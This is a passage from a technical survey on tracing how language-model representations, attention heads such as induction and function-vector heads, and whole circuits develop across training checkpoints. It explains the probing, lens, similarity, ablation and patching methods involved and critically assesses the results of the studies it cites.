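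Retraining the probe solves the problem of stale directions, but it also hides the movement. A fresh probe could score 95 per cent at every checkpoint while the model completely replaces the direction it uses. This matters for circuits, because a later head has to read the direction that an earlier head writes. If the earlier head's direction moves and the later head hasn't caught up, a fresh probe still succeeds even though the connection is broken. It helps to report three scores:

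| Fresh probe | Old probe | Old probe after realignment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The direction barely moved |
| High | Low | High | The information survived but its direction moved |
| High | Low | Low | The model now stores the information in a different arrangement |
| Low | Low | Low | A linear probe can no longer read the information |

Dingeto also produced the last of these outcomes by training a model so that its activations resembled a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Newly trained probes failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before.

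### Decoding a middle layer into words

A probe needs labels and a property chosen in advance. The logit lens needs neither. It takes the vector after some middle layer $\ell$ and sends it straight to the readout, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of next tokens for every layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used this method on models that miscount letters, to find the layers where a wrong answer displaces a correct one present earlier.

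The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last one. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two language models from 2022, this assumption fails badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in more than half of their layers the top prediction was often just the input token repeated. The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting an affine translator for each layer:

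$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the decoded probabilities and the model's final output (*LLM Microscope*, 2025).

Both lenses are harder to use across training than on a finished model because the readout changes too. On "The keys to the cabinet", a logit lens using the early checkpoint's own readout would have ranked "is" first and missed the plural subject that the final readout detected. Using the final readout at every checkpoint keeps the measurement consistent, but if it detects nothing, the information may be absent or may lie in a direction the final readout doesn't use.

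The tuned lens has a different weakness because its translators are trained to match the checkpoint's current output. If the checkpoint wrongly predicts "is", the translator will tend to learn to predict "is" as well. The lens is good at showing at which layers a prediction forms, but poor at revealing information that hasn't yet reached the output.

*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may rely on information that never appears among a lens's top-ranked tokens. The previous-token head's record "preceded by B" is a likely example, since it doesn't predict the next word at its position. A lens would probably miss this record, but a probe could find it.

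### Similarity between checkpoints

Geometric measures dispense with both labels and words. The most common one is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the vectors that two checkpoints produce for the same inputs. Put each checkpoint's vectors in the rows of a matrix, $X$ for one and $Y$ for the other, and subtract the average from every column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

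where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If $Y$ is just a rotated copy of $X$, the score is exactly 1, because rotation doesn't change any of these norms. So CKA ignores the kind of movement that breaks an old probe. What it compares is the arrangement of the inputs, for example whether two sentences that were close together at one checkpoint are still close at another.

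In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) compared checkpoints of five Pythia models with each model's final checkpoint. They measured what the attention and MLP blocks write to the residual stream, not the stream itself. A fifth of the way through training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average similarity to its final checkpoint was about 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks. For the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, it was about 0.5. Earlier layers settled first at every size, and the small models' later layers reached their final state only near the end of training.

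CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary a lot, so a circuit that works through a low-variance direction could form without changing the score much. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of the circuits have formed. The score also needs to be compared with a realistic maximum, which may be well below 1. Saphra and Lopez used a related measure, SVCCA, and found that two language models that differed only in their starting weights never scored above about 0.64.

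Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that attention layers that settled early tended to have weight matrices that used more of their available dimensions. In the 70-million-parameter model, the correlation was 1.00, but that model has only six layers.

### Counting the directions in use

The number of dimensions in use is a quantity of its own, the effective rank. To compute it for activations, find the directions along which the vectors vary, work out each direction's share $p_i$ of the total variance, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

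$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, so the effective rank is about 2.2. Three equal shares would give exactly 3. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compute the shares from the singular values of weight matrices, while activation studies generally use the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to squared singular values. Squaring 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before taking shares lowers the effective rank from 2.2 to 1.4, so figures from the two methods aren't comparable.

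Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the effective rank of the final token's vectors in OLMo and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, and the models' output at this stage was repetitive. It then grew two- to threefold, and towards the end of this stage the models' predictions matched the statistics of short word sequences most closely. As it fell again, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose sharply. OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction later on, so there may be more than three stages.

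Other researchers have seen parts of the same pattern. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), contraction followed expansion in every group of layers, but at different times. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports the early collapse in models trained on time series from random weights. A model that had already learned language seemed to skip it, which suggests that the collapse is part of learning from scratch.

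Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a linear toy model. The final contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the vectors had as many dimensions as there were classes. Real language models have very uneven token frequencies and far fewer dimensions than tokens, which is a plausible explanation for the contraction in those models, though Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

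One of the researchers' own experiments suggests caution about linking effective rank to ability. When they kept only the ten highest-variance directions in Pythia-1B, accuracy on SciQ, a science quiz with four options per question, fell from 0.838 to 0.225, which is close to chance. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 0.849. The ten directions were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this task. Effective rank could change considerably because a few such directions grew or shrank, even if the circuit being studied stayed the same.

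### The Ignition Index and its 19 checkpoints

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, uses probes to measure how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. At each checkpoint, Rahbar trained a linear probe at every layer and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies:

$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

The index is the steepness $\beta$. A high value means accuracy jumps within a layer or so, and a low value means it builds up gradually. The name comes from a theory of consciousness, but Rahbar says the index does not measure consciousness.

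In Pythia-410M, a change-detection algorithm placed a break at training step 256, with a mean index of 39.57 before it and 66.02 after. Rahbar concludes that the layers reorganise before induction heads form at about step 2,000. The figure of 2,000 comes from Olsson and colleagues' work, not from a measurement of Pythia-410M.

The signal is noisy, partly because Rahbar used only 200 sentences per task at each checkpoint. The index peaks at step 1,000 near 300, the cap on the fit, and Rahbar considers this value a likely fitting artefact. The mean of the other nine checkpoints after the break is about 40, the same as before the break. With a clearer signal, the nineteen checkpoints could support such a conclusion. They come at each doubling up to step 512 and at roughly each doubling afterwards, so steps 128 and 512 bracket the proposed change, and steps 512 and 1,000 separate it from step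 2,000.

The index is between 40 and 55 from step 0 to step 128, when the model has learned little or nothing, and mostly between 10 and 30 from step 4,000 onwards. The readings at steps 256, 512 and 2,000 must average roughly 60 to 100, so the index may have risen temporarily, but the figures don't show a lasting reorganisation.

It is also unclear whether $\beta$ refers to layer number or to depth scaled from 0 to 1. Rahbar gives the width of the transition as $4.39/\beta$ layers, which makes it 0.11 of a layer before the break and 0.07 after. Probes exist only at whole layers, so the data couldn't distinguish these widths. If $\beta$ instead refers to scaled depth, as in Rahbar's plots, the widths are 2.7 and 1.6 layers in the 24-layer model, which would be measurable.

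Rahbar ran a good control by shuffling the labels. The average index across finished models fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index does respond to real linguistic structure. But the control doesn't validate a change between two noisy checkpoints, and the same analysis found no break in Pythia-1.4B. The result is best treated as a hypothesis, which is easy to test because Pythia-410M has public checkpoints from ten training runs. A rise at step 256 would be worth explaining if it appeared in most of those runs with more sentences per task.

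### Readable information need not be used

Suppose a previous-token head has formed but no induction head exists yet. The residual stream at token C encodes that the previous token was B, and a probe can decode this almost perfectly, but no later component uses it. Thousands of training steps later, an induction head starts to depend on this information, yet the probe's score hasn't changed. Probing would correctly identify when the information appeared, but not when the circuit began to work.

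A causal test changes the vector and lets the model finish its calculation. To remove what a probe reads, take its weight vector, scale it to length one to get $\hat{w}$, and replace $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat{w}\cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

A newly trained probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the removal until new probes do no better than chance. This is the idea behind amnesic probing, a test that Rahbar leaves to future work. In the example, removing the record would have no effect at the early checkpoint but would damage the copying of repeated patterns at the later one. Running the test at every checkpoint gives a second curve, and the gap between the two curves is the time when the information was present but unused.

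Removing a property can also do unrelated harm. If removing an equally large random part of the vector lowers accuracy just as much, the drop is weak evidence that the model uses the property. Activation patching avoids creating unnatural vectors by replacing the vector with one from another real input. In Kendiukhov's example, a researcher saves an activation while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and inserts it while the model processes one about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the model was using information in that activation. When the activation is the whole residual stream at one position, the test doesn't identify which head or MLP block added the information, because the stream combines all their outputs.

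## How are attention heads seen to acquire their functions?

Researchers can follow a single head through training because its attention weights show which positions it draws on. They choose an input on which a known function would produce a distinctive attention pattern, run that input through every checkpoint, and measure how closely each head's attention matches the pattern.

### Scores on repeated random tokens

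To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a string of random tokens and then the same string again, such as "fox cup red sun fox cup red sun". At the second "cup", a model that copies should predict "red". These are made-up attention weights at that position for four kinds of head:

| Head | fox (1) | cup (2) | red (3) | sun (4) | fox (5) | cup (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
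| Previous-token | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.85** | 0.03 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.05 | **0.82** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Sink | **0.93** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The induction head puts 0.80 of its attention on the token that followed the first "cup". Its prefix-matching score is the average of this quantity over the second half of the sequence. Suppose it also gives the right token 0.70 at the second "fox", 0.90 at the second "red" and 0.60 at the second "sun" (where the right token is the second "fox"). It then scores (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.75. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a string of 50 random tokens and average over 1,000 such sequences:

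$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} A(50+j,\; j+1)$$

where $A(m, n)$ is the head's attention from position $m$ to position $n$. Position $50+j$ repeats the token at position $j$, so position $j+1$ holds the token that came next the first time. The previous-token score is simply the average attention from each position to the one before it.

Attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what it does with it, so researchers also compute a copying score. They take the vector the head writes when it attends to "red", multiply it by the unembedding matrix and check whether the output score for "red" rises relative to the average token's. A rise of 2 would multiply the odds of "red" by about 7.4 relative to a token whose score didn't change. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it shows both prefix matching and copying. They test heads on random tokens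 because, in ordinary text, a head could seem to match prefixes just by attending to words that plausibly come next.

Some researchers identify induction heads without the copying score. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that prefix matching is specific to induction heads, while less relevant heads also tend to copy. About 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. Omitting the copying score is risky in large models, though. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, meaning that these heads made the token they attended to less likely.

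### Four changes in one window

Most research on heads during training builds on work by Olsson and colleagues, who scored the heads of 34 models, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, and they saved 200 checkpoints of each, about 50 million tokens apart. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

In every model with at least two layers, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the full-scale models and between 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. The in-context learning score jumped and the loss curve had a bump in the same window.

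The fourth change was in the predictions as a whole. The researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, treated those losses as a point in 10,000-dimensional space, and plotted the points along the two directions in which they varied most. Each model's path through this plot turned sharply during the window.

The coincidence is less precise in the full-scale models than it sounds. Their checkpoints were saved at each doubling of the number of steps, so the models with up to 16 layers have only one inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. As with Pythia's checkpoints, that is too few to show the order in which the changes happened. The small models have plenty of checkpoints, but their learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, which is a possible confounder. The increasing learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since the one-layer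 models followed the same schedule and showed none of the changes.

Ablations gave the strongest evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the score, apparently because the damaged model had more left to learn from context. The researchers did no ablations on the full-scale models, where the evidence is mainly timing.

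Prefix matching can develop to some extent even when copying does not reduce the training loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores the loss on any token that induction could predict. It reports that the abrupt transition disappeared, but weaker prefix matching remained. This may be because previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can use their output.

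Some heads may also start out slightly predisposed to become induction heads. When the researchers supplied previous-token information from a later checkpoint to the model at initialisation, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded were among the top five prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. A score of 0.122 is still low, so these heads had a tendency to match prefixes but were not yet working induction heads.

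### Induction heads and attention sinks

In trained models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its attention somewhere harmless. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares when sink heads and induction heads form in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE.

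Xu ran 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A later returns. At the second A, Xu measured each head's selectivity, which is its attention to the target position divided by its average attention to other positions. The threshold is 50 for an induction head, 100 for a previous-token head, and 30 for a sink. For example, a head that gives the target 0.2 of its attention and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over 200 positions gives each of those 0.004, so its selectivity is 50 and it qualifies as an induction head.

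As a check, Xu also computed selectivity for randomly chosen target positions in Pythia. The 99th percentile of these chance scores stayed between 1.4 and 2.1 at five points in training, which suggests that one threshold can be used throughout training. But the choice of threshold strongly affects the circuit's size. At the end of training, 33 heads exceeded the 99th percentile, while Xu's final induction circuit contains three.

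These are the first checkpoints at which each model reached three of Xu's milestones, in tokens:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

According to Xu, OLMo 1B and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web text. Xu concludes that attention sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction heads in these two models. That ratio compares when the first three induction heads form with when half of all the model's heads show attention sinks. If the milestone for sinks is 10 per cent of heads instead, the ratio for OLMoE is only about two. The true ratio could be larger, because OLMoE's first public checkpoint is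 at 20 billion tokens and its induction heads may have formed long before then.

The evidence for when sinks begin in OLMo is inconsistent. Xu dates the first sink head to 10 billion tokens in one passage, but elsewhere reports none up to 52 billion. Xu also describes ten checkpoints for each model, while the table lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. We can safely conclude that sink heads keep multiplying long after the first induction heads appear, but not that sinks start 10 to 20 times later.

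Pythia's date of 6 billion tokens is also too late. The main series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but Xu's check on chance scores included step 1,000, at 2.1 billion, when the strongest head already had an induction selectivity of 125. No head had passed the threshold at 1.1 billion, so Pythia's first induction head formed between those two checkpoints, slightly before the window that Olsson and colleagues found in their full-scale models.

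Xu describes sinks as growing gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but in a sharp phase transition in OLMo, where the share of sink heads rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training run, so the change may have been gradual there too. The location of sinks was more consistent across the models. None had a sink head in its first two layers at any checkpoint, and the first ones appeared towards the middle of the network.

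### Early induction heads are often not the final ones

A researcher who starts with the induction heads in a finished model and traces them back through training will miss any heads that lost the role along the way. Xu avoided this by scoring every head at each checkpoint. To compare the first set of induction heads with the final set, Xu divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

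The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. Pythia had similar changes. In OLMo, however, no induction head dropped out, so the low overlap reflects new heads joining. Varying the threshold from 30 to 100 kept the overlap between 0.2 and 0.5. Sink heads, by contrast, remained sinks in all three models once they had formed.

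Xu had only one training run per model, but *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result across ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The study follows the heads involved in grammatical agreement. The researchers ranked heads by whether each was necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, without relying on a chosen attention pattern. The top three heads changed during training in every run. A small change in ranking can alter a top-three list, but the turnover is unlikely to be a quirk of one seed because it occurred in all ten runs.

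Researchers can learn only a limited amount about the final circuit from an early checkpoint. Xu found two-thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, which would greatly reduce the work of finding the circuit. But the same early search also finds strong heads that later drop out, and researchers can't identify these temporary heads from their scores.

### From copying to function vectors

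Some induction heads later become function-vector heads, which write a vector that represents the task in the prompt. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, up →", where the task is to give the opposite, a language model can answer "down" even though it can't copy that word from the prompt. Adding the task's vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

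Yin and Steinhardt score a head for this role in three steps:

1. Run many prompts for one task and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In symbols,

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

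where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output and $y$ is the right answer. If the replacement raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, the score is 0.07. The researchers averaged over 37 tasks. Unlike a prefix-matching score, this one involves an intervention, so it measures an effect on the output.

Researchers measured the induction and function-vector scores of attention heads at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Many of these heads had early induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell as the new function developed. The researchers found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

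In the fully trained models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Removing induction heads with low function-vector scores did about as little harm as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is late in a text than early in it. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models.

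Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the heads that change. Induction may be an early stage that ends once a head has learned something better. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is now split between the two. They prefer the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with little induction activity still greatly harms performance. They admit that it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

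Accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise around step 1,000, long before function-vector heads appeared, so something else must have produced the early gains. Induction heads are the obvious candidates, but ablations on a fully trained model can't show what an early checkpoint depended on. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

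### Heads that matter without showing the pattern

A score detects only the pattern that researchers designed it for. A head that loses the pattern may have stopped contributing to the behaviour, or it may be contributing in another way. Xu tested this by ablating heads that had lost their induction pattern, and measuring how often the model still predicted B after the second A. Around the time these heads formed, removing them as a group cost about 10 percentage points of accuracy in both Pythia and OLMoE. At the end of training, the results depended on what the heads had become:

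| Heads removed | Final pattern | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three former induction heads | Sink | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, former induction head in layer 10 | Sink | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, former induction head in layer 6 | Duplicate-token | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, head in layer 3, never an induction head | Duplicate-token | −3.2 |

The last head most clearly shows what a score can miss. Its induction selectivity never exceeded 1, so no reasonable threshold would have included it, yet the task depended on it. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average. A drop of 3.2 points is large here because the final models got only 4 to 5 per cent of these predictions right. This low starting accuracy is also a weakness, since Xu notes that a single set of random control heads could shift the result by several points. Xu therefore used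 four to eight sets for each comparison.

Xu's ablation shows that the duplicate-token head matters, but not how it contributes. Xu argues that finding the earlier A is a step in induction. In the standard circuit, though, the previous-token head has already marked B as "preceded by A", so the induction head can find B directly. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the next position. That circuit relies on position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds this information explicitly, but OLMoE's Llama-style design does not.

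The result for sink heads is also limited, because Xu tested them only on copying random tokens. A head could be useless for that and still do something else on real text. For example, a sequence of random tokens contains no task for a function-vector head to encode, so such a head might simply attend to the first token. Some of Pythia's apparent sinks could be function-vector heads, which would be easy to check with Yin and Steinhardt's score.

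A head with a high prefix-matching score can also do more than the score measures. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that copied random tokens but also helped with translation, or matched a line such as "April frog" to earlier lines that paired a month with an animal. A prefix-matching curve would show when the simple copying developed, but not when the other abilities did.

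Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, measured how much of a head's effect its attention pattern accounts for by replacing the attention weights in two-layer models with idealised ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and the first token recovered only about 65 per cent. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points.

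Induction scores are no use for studying the heads that form on some other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, from the 2026 ICML conference, examines sparse modular addition, in which a model adds some of the numbers in a list and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Specialised attention circuits that can solve the task, which the researchers call clustering heads, emerged during training. The researchers found them by watching how the vectors representing the tokens moved, which is feasible in a small, controlled setting. Learning proceeded in two stages. There were also sudden spikes in the loss, which the researchers attribute to sharp curvature in the layers that rescale the vectors, so an abrupt change in loss doesn't always mean that a head has acquired a function.

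Researchers can look for signs of specialisation without specifying a pattern. Xu computed the effective rank of each head's output over the 2,000 sequences. For Pythia's strongest final induction head, the effective rank rose from 2.6 to 27 by step 256, when the head's induction selectivity was still only 0.2. The measure was high for many sink heads and for heads in the first two layers too, so researchers can use it to identify heads worth watching but not to predict what those heads will do.

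Ablation can also miss a head's importance. For their main results, Olsson and colleagues removed a head's output but kept every later head's attention weights as they were in the intact model. This isolates the head's contribution to the information that later heads move. A previous-token head helps mainly by changing where the induction head attends, so it can appear almost irrelevant when those weights are frozen, even though the circuit can't work without it.

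## How is a whole circuit followed from checkpoint to checkpoint?

Researchers follow a whole circuit because scoring heads one at a time can miss how the heads work together. At each checkpoint, they rank every attention head, MLP block and connection between them by its effect on one task, and keep the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They then compare the circuits across checkpoints.

### Patching one pair of sentences

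A standard task is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John". Only one word differs, so anything the model does for both sentences, such as predicting that a name comes next, cancels out when the two are compared.

Researchers measure how strongly the model favors "Mary" over "John" by the logit difference, the output score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It might be +3 on the original sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. To measure one head's effect by activation patching, they run the model on the original sentence but replace that head's output with its output on the corrupted sentence. If the logit difference falls from +3 to +1.8, the head's effect is −1.2.

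A connection between two components is an edge. To patch an edge, researchers change only what one later component receives from one earlier component. The residual stream is a sum, so they can subtract the earlier component's original output from the later one's input and add the corrupted output instead.

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Exact patching takes two runs for each edge on each sentence pair, according to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. With 70 pairs, it takes about 4.5 million runs for one checkpoint, and each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints.

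### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching avoids these runs by treating the model as if it were linear. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it estimates the change in the logit difference $M$ as

$$\Delta M \approx (x'_u - x_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted sentences, and the gradient $\partial M/\partial x_v$ is the change in $M$ per unit change in each number that $v$ receives. Suppose $u$ outputs (1.0, 0.5) on the original sentence and (0.2, 0.9) on the corrupted one, a difference of (−0.8, +0.4). With a gradient of (1.5, −0.5), the estimate is −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply these numbers for every edge in the model.

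The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced the method, found that they correlated fairly weakly with the results of exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overestimated effects by a factor of about two.

Zero gradients are a particular problem. Suppose $M$ rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays flat. The activation is 5 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers $M$ by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

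*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) deals with this by averaging gradients along a straight line between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. The resulting method, EAP-IG, gives each edge the score

$$S(u\to v) = (x'_u - x_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted sentences. If five steps take the activation through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −2.0, much closer to the true −2.5. Each extra step needs another gradient, so the cost grows in proportion to $m$.

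### Faithfulness and overlap

Researchers also have to decide how far down the ranking the circuit should extend. They keep the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, hold every other edge at its corrupted value and see how much of the behaviour survives. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{original}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M_{\text{model}}(\text{original}) - M(\text{corrupted})}$$

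If the circuit alone reaches +1.8 where the full model reaches +3, and the baseline is −3, its faithfulness is (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.8. The result depends on whether researchers replace the rest of the model with corrupted values, averages or zeros. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

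Faithfulness is especially unreliable early in training. If the full model's logit difference changes by only 0.1 between the two sentences and the circuit's changes by 0.4, faithfulness is 4. Wu and colleagues found the same effect across sentences in trained models, where extreme scores were mostly due to a weak response from the full model rather than a bad circuit.

Researchers compare circuits from two checkpoints using the Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Xu applied to sets of induction heads. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 contain 120 different edges between them, so their index is 80 / 120 = 0.67. A difference in size also lowers the index. If one circuit has 50 edges and the other contains all of them plus 50 more, the index is 0.5. Two random selections of 5 per cent of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.03.

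### The algorithm stays while its parts change

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the whole Pythia training run of 300 billion tokens. In the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG at every checkpoint to look for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. In the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance, because finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

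| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a drink to" | Mary | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 200 |

Every model except the smallest ended with about the same performance on these tasks. Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster, and on IOI the two largest learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

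Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which certain attention heads form may set this limit. They scored the heads in each circuit for four functions:

| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the token | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Around the same time |
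| Name-mover | Attends to the correct name and copies it | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of a repeated word the model already expects | Similar period, but at varying speeds |

The heads appeared just before or as performance improved, and exact interventions confirmed that such heads took part in the circuits. This is strong evidence that they were responsible for the improvement. The timing is only approximate, though, because Pythia's checkpoints are so widely spaced that heads that seem to appear at the same time in two models could have formed up to 2 billion tokens apart.

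Individual attention heads did not always keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance stayed steady through these changes.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M model solves IOI. Induction heads, and duplicate-token heads in some of the larger models, detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from that name and towards the other. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads then adjust the scores of the two names.

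The researchers tested each step by path patching, which changes one group of heads and lets the change reach the output only through a chosen later group. They then divided this effect by the effect of changing everything upstream of the later group. For example, if changing the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5 through the name-movers, and changing everything upstream of the name-movers lowers it by 2.5, the S-inhibition heads account for 60 per cent of the total effect.

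The percentages were generally above 50, and above 70 for the final step. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the model kept using these three steps, but a score of 50 per cent does not rule out other mechanisms. The researchers started the test only once every type of head was present in the circuit, so they could not have detected a different algorithm that came first.

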